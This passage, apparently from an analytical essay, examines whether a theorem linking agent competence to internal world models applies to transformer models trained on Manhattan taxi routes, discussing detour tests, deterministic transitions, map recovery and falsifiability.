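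Manhattan easily meets most of them. It has finitely many intersections, the streets don't change during the experiment, and there are eight possible directions. The remaining condition is that some sequence of actions must lead from any state to any other. The automaton that Vafa and colleagues define violates this in three ways:

- Its states include the destination, which never changes during a ride.
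- An illegal move leads to a state with no exit.
- So does the marker that ends a ride.

These features come from how the task is described rather than from the streets. In the theorem, a destination is a goal, so the state can be just the current intersection, and the end marker can be dropped. An illegal move can leave the taxi where it is, as a blocked move does in the maze that Lu and colleagues used.

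One-way streets aren't a problem as long as there is some route back. Vafa and colleagues don't say whether every intersection can reach every other, and cutting off the road network at the edge of Manhattan may have left a few without a route to or from the rest. This matters little, for a reason that comes from the proof.

### Is the error really zero?

In this version of Manhattan, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1. The error bound in Theorem 1 contains the factor *P*(1 − *P*), so the bound is zero for every transition, even for an agent that is allowed to fail 90% of the time. This result is surprising enough to be worth checking.

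Suppose that going northeast from corner A leads to corner B. In the proof, the agent bets on the outcome of *N* attempts: either at most *k* of them end at B, or more than *k* do. Every attempt will end at B, so for any *k* below *N* the first bet always loses and the second always wins. An agent with a failure rate below 1 must therefore choose the second. It changes its choice only at *k* = *N*, so the estimate *k*/*N* is exactly 1. If northeast doesn't lead to B, the agent always bets on "at most *k*", and the procedure returns 0. Both estimates match the true probabilities, so the bound is correct.

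The result requires the estimate *k*/*N*. The paper's other estimate, which is half a step lower, would give 0.95 after ten attempts. The proof's closing remark is wrong about which option the agent never chooses when *P* = 0, but this doesn't affect the result. The proof also excludes transitions from a corner to itself, which occur here after illegal moves. Their probability is one minus the total probability of the other transitions, so the procedure can recover them too.

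In a deterministic world, one attempt is also enough to settle whether northeast leads from A to B, using a goal of depth 3 with only two alternatives. (The published formula gives zero at depth 2 as well, but the shortest goal in the proof has depth 3.) The taxi only has to be able to reach A after either opening move, not return there afterwards, so a few stranded corners elsewhere don't matter.

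But the theorem's premise is much stricter in this world than it looks. If neither the streets nor the agent involves chance, the agent either always achieves a given goal or never does, so its failure rate on each achievable goal is either 0 or 1. To keep that rate below 1 on every achievable goal, the agent has to achieve all of them every time.

For an agent that randomizes, Cifuentes requires a failure rate below one half. In a deterministic world, such an agent must choose the possible option more than half the time, so every street can still be identified correctly from its more frequent choice. Whether or not it randomizes, an agent that meets the premises cannot behave as if the map were wrong.

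### What the shortest-path model can't do

The shortest-path model meets some of the theorem's conditions on the agent. It is deterministic when it always takes its most probable turn, as it did in the detour test. It can't observe the taxi's location, but this doesn't exclude it, because the theorem covers agents that ignore some of the information available to them, and the origin and the turns together determine where the taxi is.

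The model does not handle the range of goals the theorem requires. It accepts only destinations, which are goals of depth 1, and its input cannot express an either-or bet. One could object that it is unfair to call the model incompetent at tasks nobody can give it. The detour test is a fairer substitute. The theorem does not cover interference with a trip, but a detour imposes much the same task as "turn west here, then go to this address", which is a legitimate goal of depth 2. The model almost never finished a trip after a detour.

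It is also unreliable on undisturbed trips that differ from ordinary taxi rides. About 25% of its routes between random pairs of intersections were invalid, compared with 35% for the model trained on noisy shortest paths.

The shortest-path model is therefore not a counterexample to the recovery claim or the use claim. It resembles the heater with a fixed output, which keeps the room at the right temperature only as long as conditions don't change.

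The model may still have a map in the theorem's weak sense. The shortest trip between two neighbouring corners is usually the street that joins them, so a model that gave perfect directions for every pair of corners would reveal most streets through its one-turn answers. Such a model couldn't succeed by circling like the ring-road driver, because it has to announce its arrival without seeing where it is. The actual model had no one-street trips in its training data, and nobody has reported how it handles them. Its answers without detours might contain a better map than its behaviour after detours suggests.

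### Could anything refute the claim?

A sceptic could object that if every failure shows that the system lacked the required competence, no experiment can count against the claim.

Experiments can't refute Theorem 1, which is proved, but they can refute the broader idea that systems that cope with varied situations tend to have good internal maps. Doing so requires measuring competence and the map separately. Richens and colleagues stress that competence is measurable, and the Manhattan work shows how to measure the two separately. Its detour test uses only a model's routes, while its position edits test the model's internal activity.

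The results fit the broader idea, though they could have contradicted it. Of the five Manhattan models that Beckmann and colleagues compared, the two that almost never completed harsh detours had poor maps, and the three that usually completed them had good ones. But five models is a small sample, and the two groups also differ in training data. A small random-walk model tracked during training is more informative, because its data came from the same source throughout. It got better at detours as it learned to tell individual intersections apart, although a common cause, such as training in general, could still explain both improvements.

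This reply works less well for Theorem 1. In a deterministic world, each of the theorem's either-or goals amounts to the question "does this street lead to that corner?" An agent that always answers correctly has the right map almost by definition. Because competence at these goals is not independent of the map, the theorem is safe from counterexamples but less informative about how networks work. Detours are a more independent measure, but there is no theorem showing that success with them requires a map. The defence can therefore claim the certainty of the theorem or the empirical interest of the detour test, but not both at once.

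Anyone who kept raising the standard for competence could fairly be accused of making the claim unfalsifiable. Suppose a model completed nearly every route between every pair of corners, even with adversarial detours, and no method could recover the streets from its behaviour or internal activity. Defenders of the broader idea should accept that as a counterexample rather than reply that the model was never tested on either-or bets.

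### Does the theorem apply to anything real?

Lu and colleagues make the opposite complaint. They argue that an imperfect agent exceeds any given failure rate on some sufficiently deep goal. If so, the theorem might be true but apply to no useful system. In a deterministic world, the problem arises even for agents with memory, as long as they don't randomize, because a single reliable failure puts the failure rate at 1.

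The theorem can still be informative in reverse, even if no agent meets its premises. If the map recovered from an agent contains a mistake, the agent must fail at some goal. Richens and colleagues use the theorem this way when discussing the limits of AI. They argue that if nobody can learn an accurate model of a domain, no agent can be guaranteed to succeed at long tasks there.

Another reply is that good average performance can also imply a mostly accurate world model. In the experiment by Richens and colleagues, where every agent violated the premises, the recovered model got worse only gradually as the agents became less competent. A short argument that isn't in their paper gives a similar guarantee for deterministic worlds. Suppose the agent is given one either-or goal for each possible transition. An entry in the recovered map is wrong only if the agent chooses an impossible option,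 in which case it fails at that goal. The share of wrong entries therefore can't exceed the share of goals on which the agent fails.

An average can make an agent look better than it is, however. With 4,580 intersections, eight directions and 4,579 possible next corners, there are about 168 million questions, and only 9,846 of them concern real streets. An agent could see its location, wander until it reaches the right corner, and always bet that the next move won't lead to the named corner. It would fail on only about one question in 17,000, but the map recovered from it would contain no streets, so a useful average has to give real streets much more weight.

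The same caution applies to the original experiment. Its environment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, most with probability zero. If the average error covers all 2,000, as the paper's definition suggests, estimating zero everywhere would give an average error of 0.05. That is lower than the error of the models recovered from the best-trained agents at depth 10 (0.066), though not at depth 50 (0.034). The steady improvement with depth is still evidence of recovery, but the small errors are less impressive than they look. This concern doesn't apply if the average covers only transitions that can occur.

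Lu and colleagues respond by certifying an agent one transition at a time, because success often depends on a few critical steps. An agent that shops online, for example, has to log in, choose the right version of a product and submit the order, but it may not need to know the rest of the site.

The audit in their paper doesn't work for Manhattan, though. It depends on finding a point where the agent starts to prefer fewer successful attempts over more. If a street always leads to the same corner, more successes are always at least as good a bet, so a competent agent need never reach such a point. If it does prefer fewer, which it can do harmlessly when both options are impossible, the audit's calculated range excludes the true probability of 1. Either way, the audit can't certify any real street. Lu and colleagues reported error measurements for transitions with probabilities between 0.05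 and 0.95, where this problem doesn't arise. For a deterministic grid, the single either-or question is a simple replacement that keeps the idea of partial certification.

Richens and colleagues also mention a version of the theorem that does not require competence. It assumes instead that the agent acts consistently with its own model of the world, accurate or not, and the algorithm then recovers that model. This version would cover much weaker systems, but it also assumes that the system has a coherent model, which the taxi results call into question.

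### A robust model with inconsistent outputs

The random-walk taxi model is harder to dismiss as a counterexample. It handles frequent detours yet scored only 0.50 on compression, so it seems to have achieved robust success without a coherent world model.

A defender of the claim could answer that the model doesn't meet the theorem's premises either, because it accepts only destinations and often fails under the harshest detours. This is true, but the model is robust by any ordinary standard, so relying on this answer would invite the complaint that the claim is unfalsifiable.

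A better answer is that recovery doesn't require coherence. The recovery claim is that some way of questioning the system yields the right map, even if some of the system's outputs disagree with that map. The procedure behind Theorem 1 uses only the agent's first actions on a small set of goals, so an agent could pass it and behave inconsistently everywhere else. The compression test is much more demanding, since a single disagreement fails a pair of histories.

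One might be able to recover the streets from the random-walk model's outputs by giving it an origin, a few turns and a destination, then checking whether it predicts that the ride is over. Beckmann and colleagues ran a related test on 1,500 moments from training rides. When the destination was the taxi's current corner, the model gave the end marker an average probability of 0.55. When they changed the destination to a corner at least 15 moves away, the average was below 0.001.

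Repeating the test with neighbouring corners as destinations would show whether the outputs identify the exact corner. If they do, one could trace the map street by street from the model's behaviour alone. Vafa and colleagues drew their tangled map from long routes between random corners, where this model makes many more mistakes, so their drawing doesn't rule out tracing the map this way.

The internal evidence is firmer. Editing the model's representation of its position usually changes its next turn to fit the new position, so the model has a map of intersections and uses it. It therefore supports the use claim, despite its compression score. But it refutes the stronger claim that a system must behave consistently in every situation to handle many of them.
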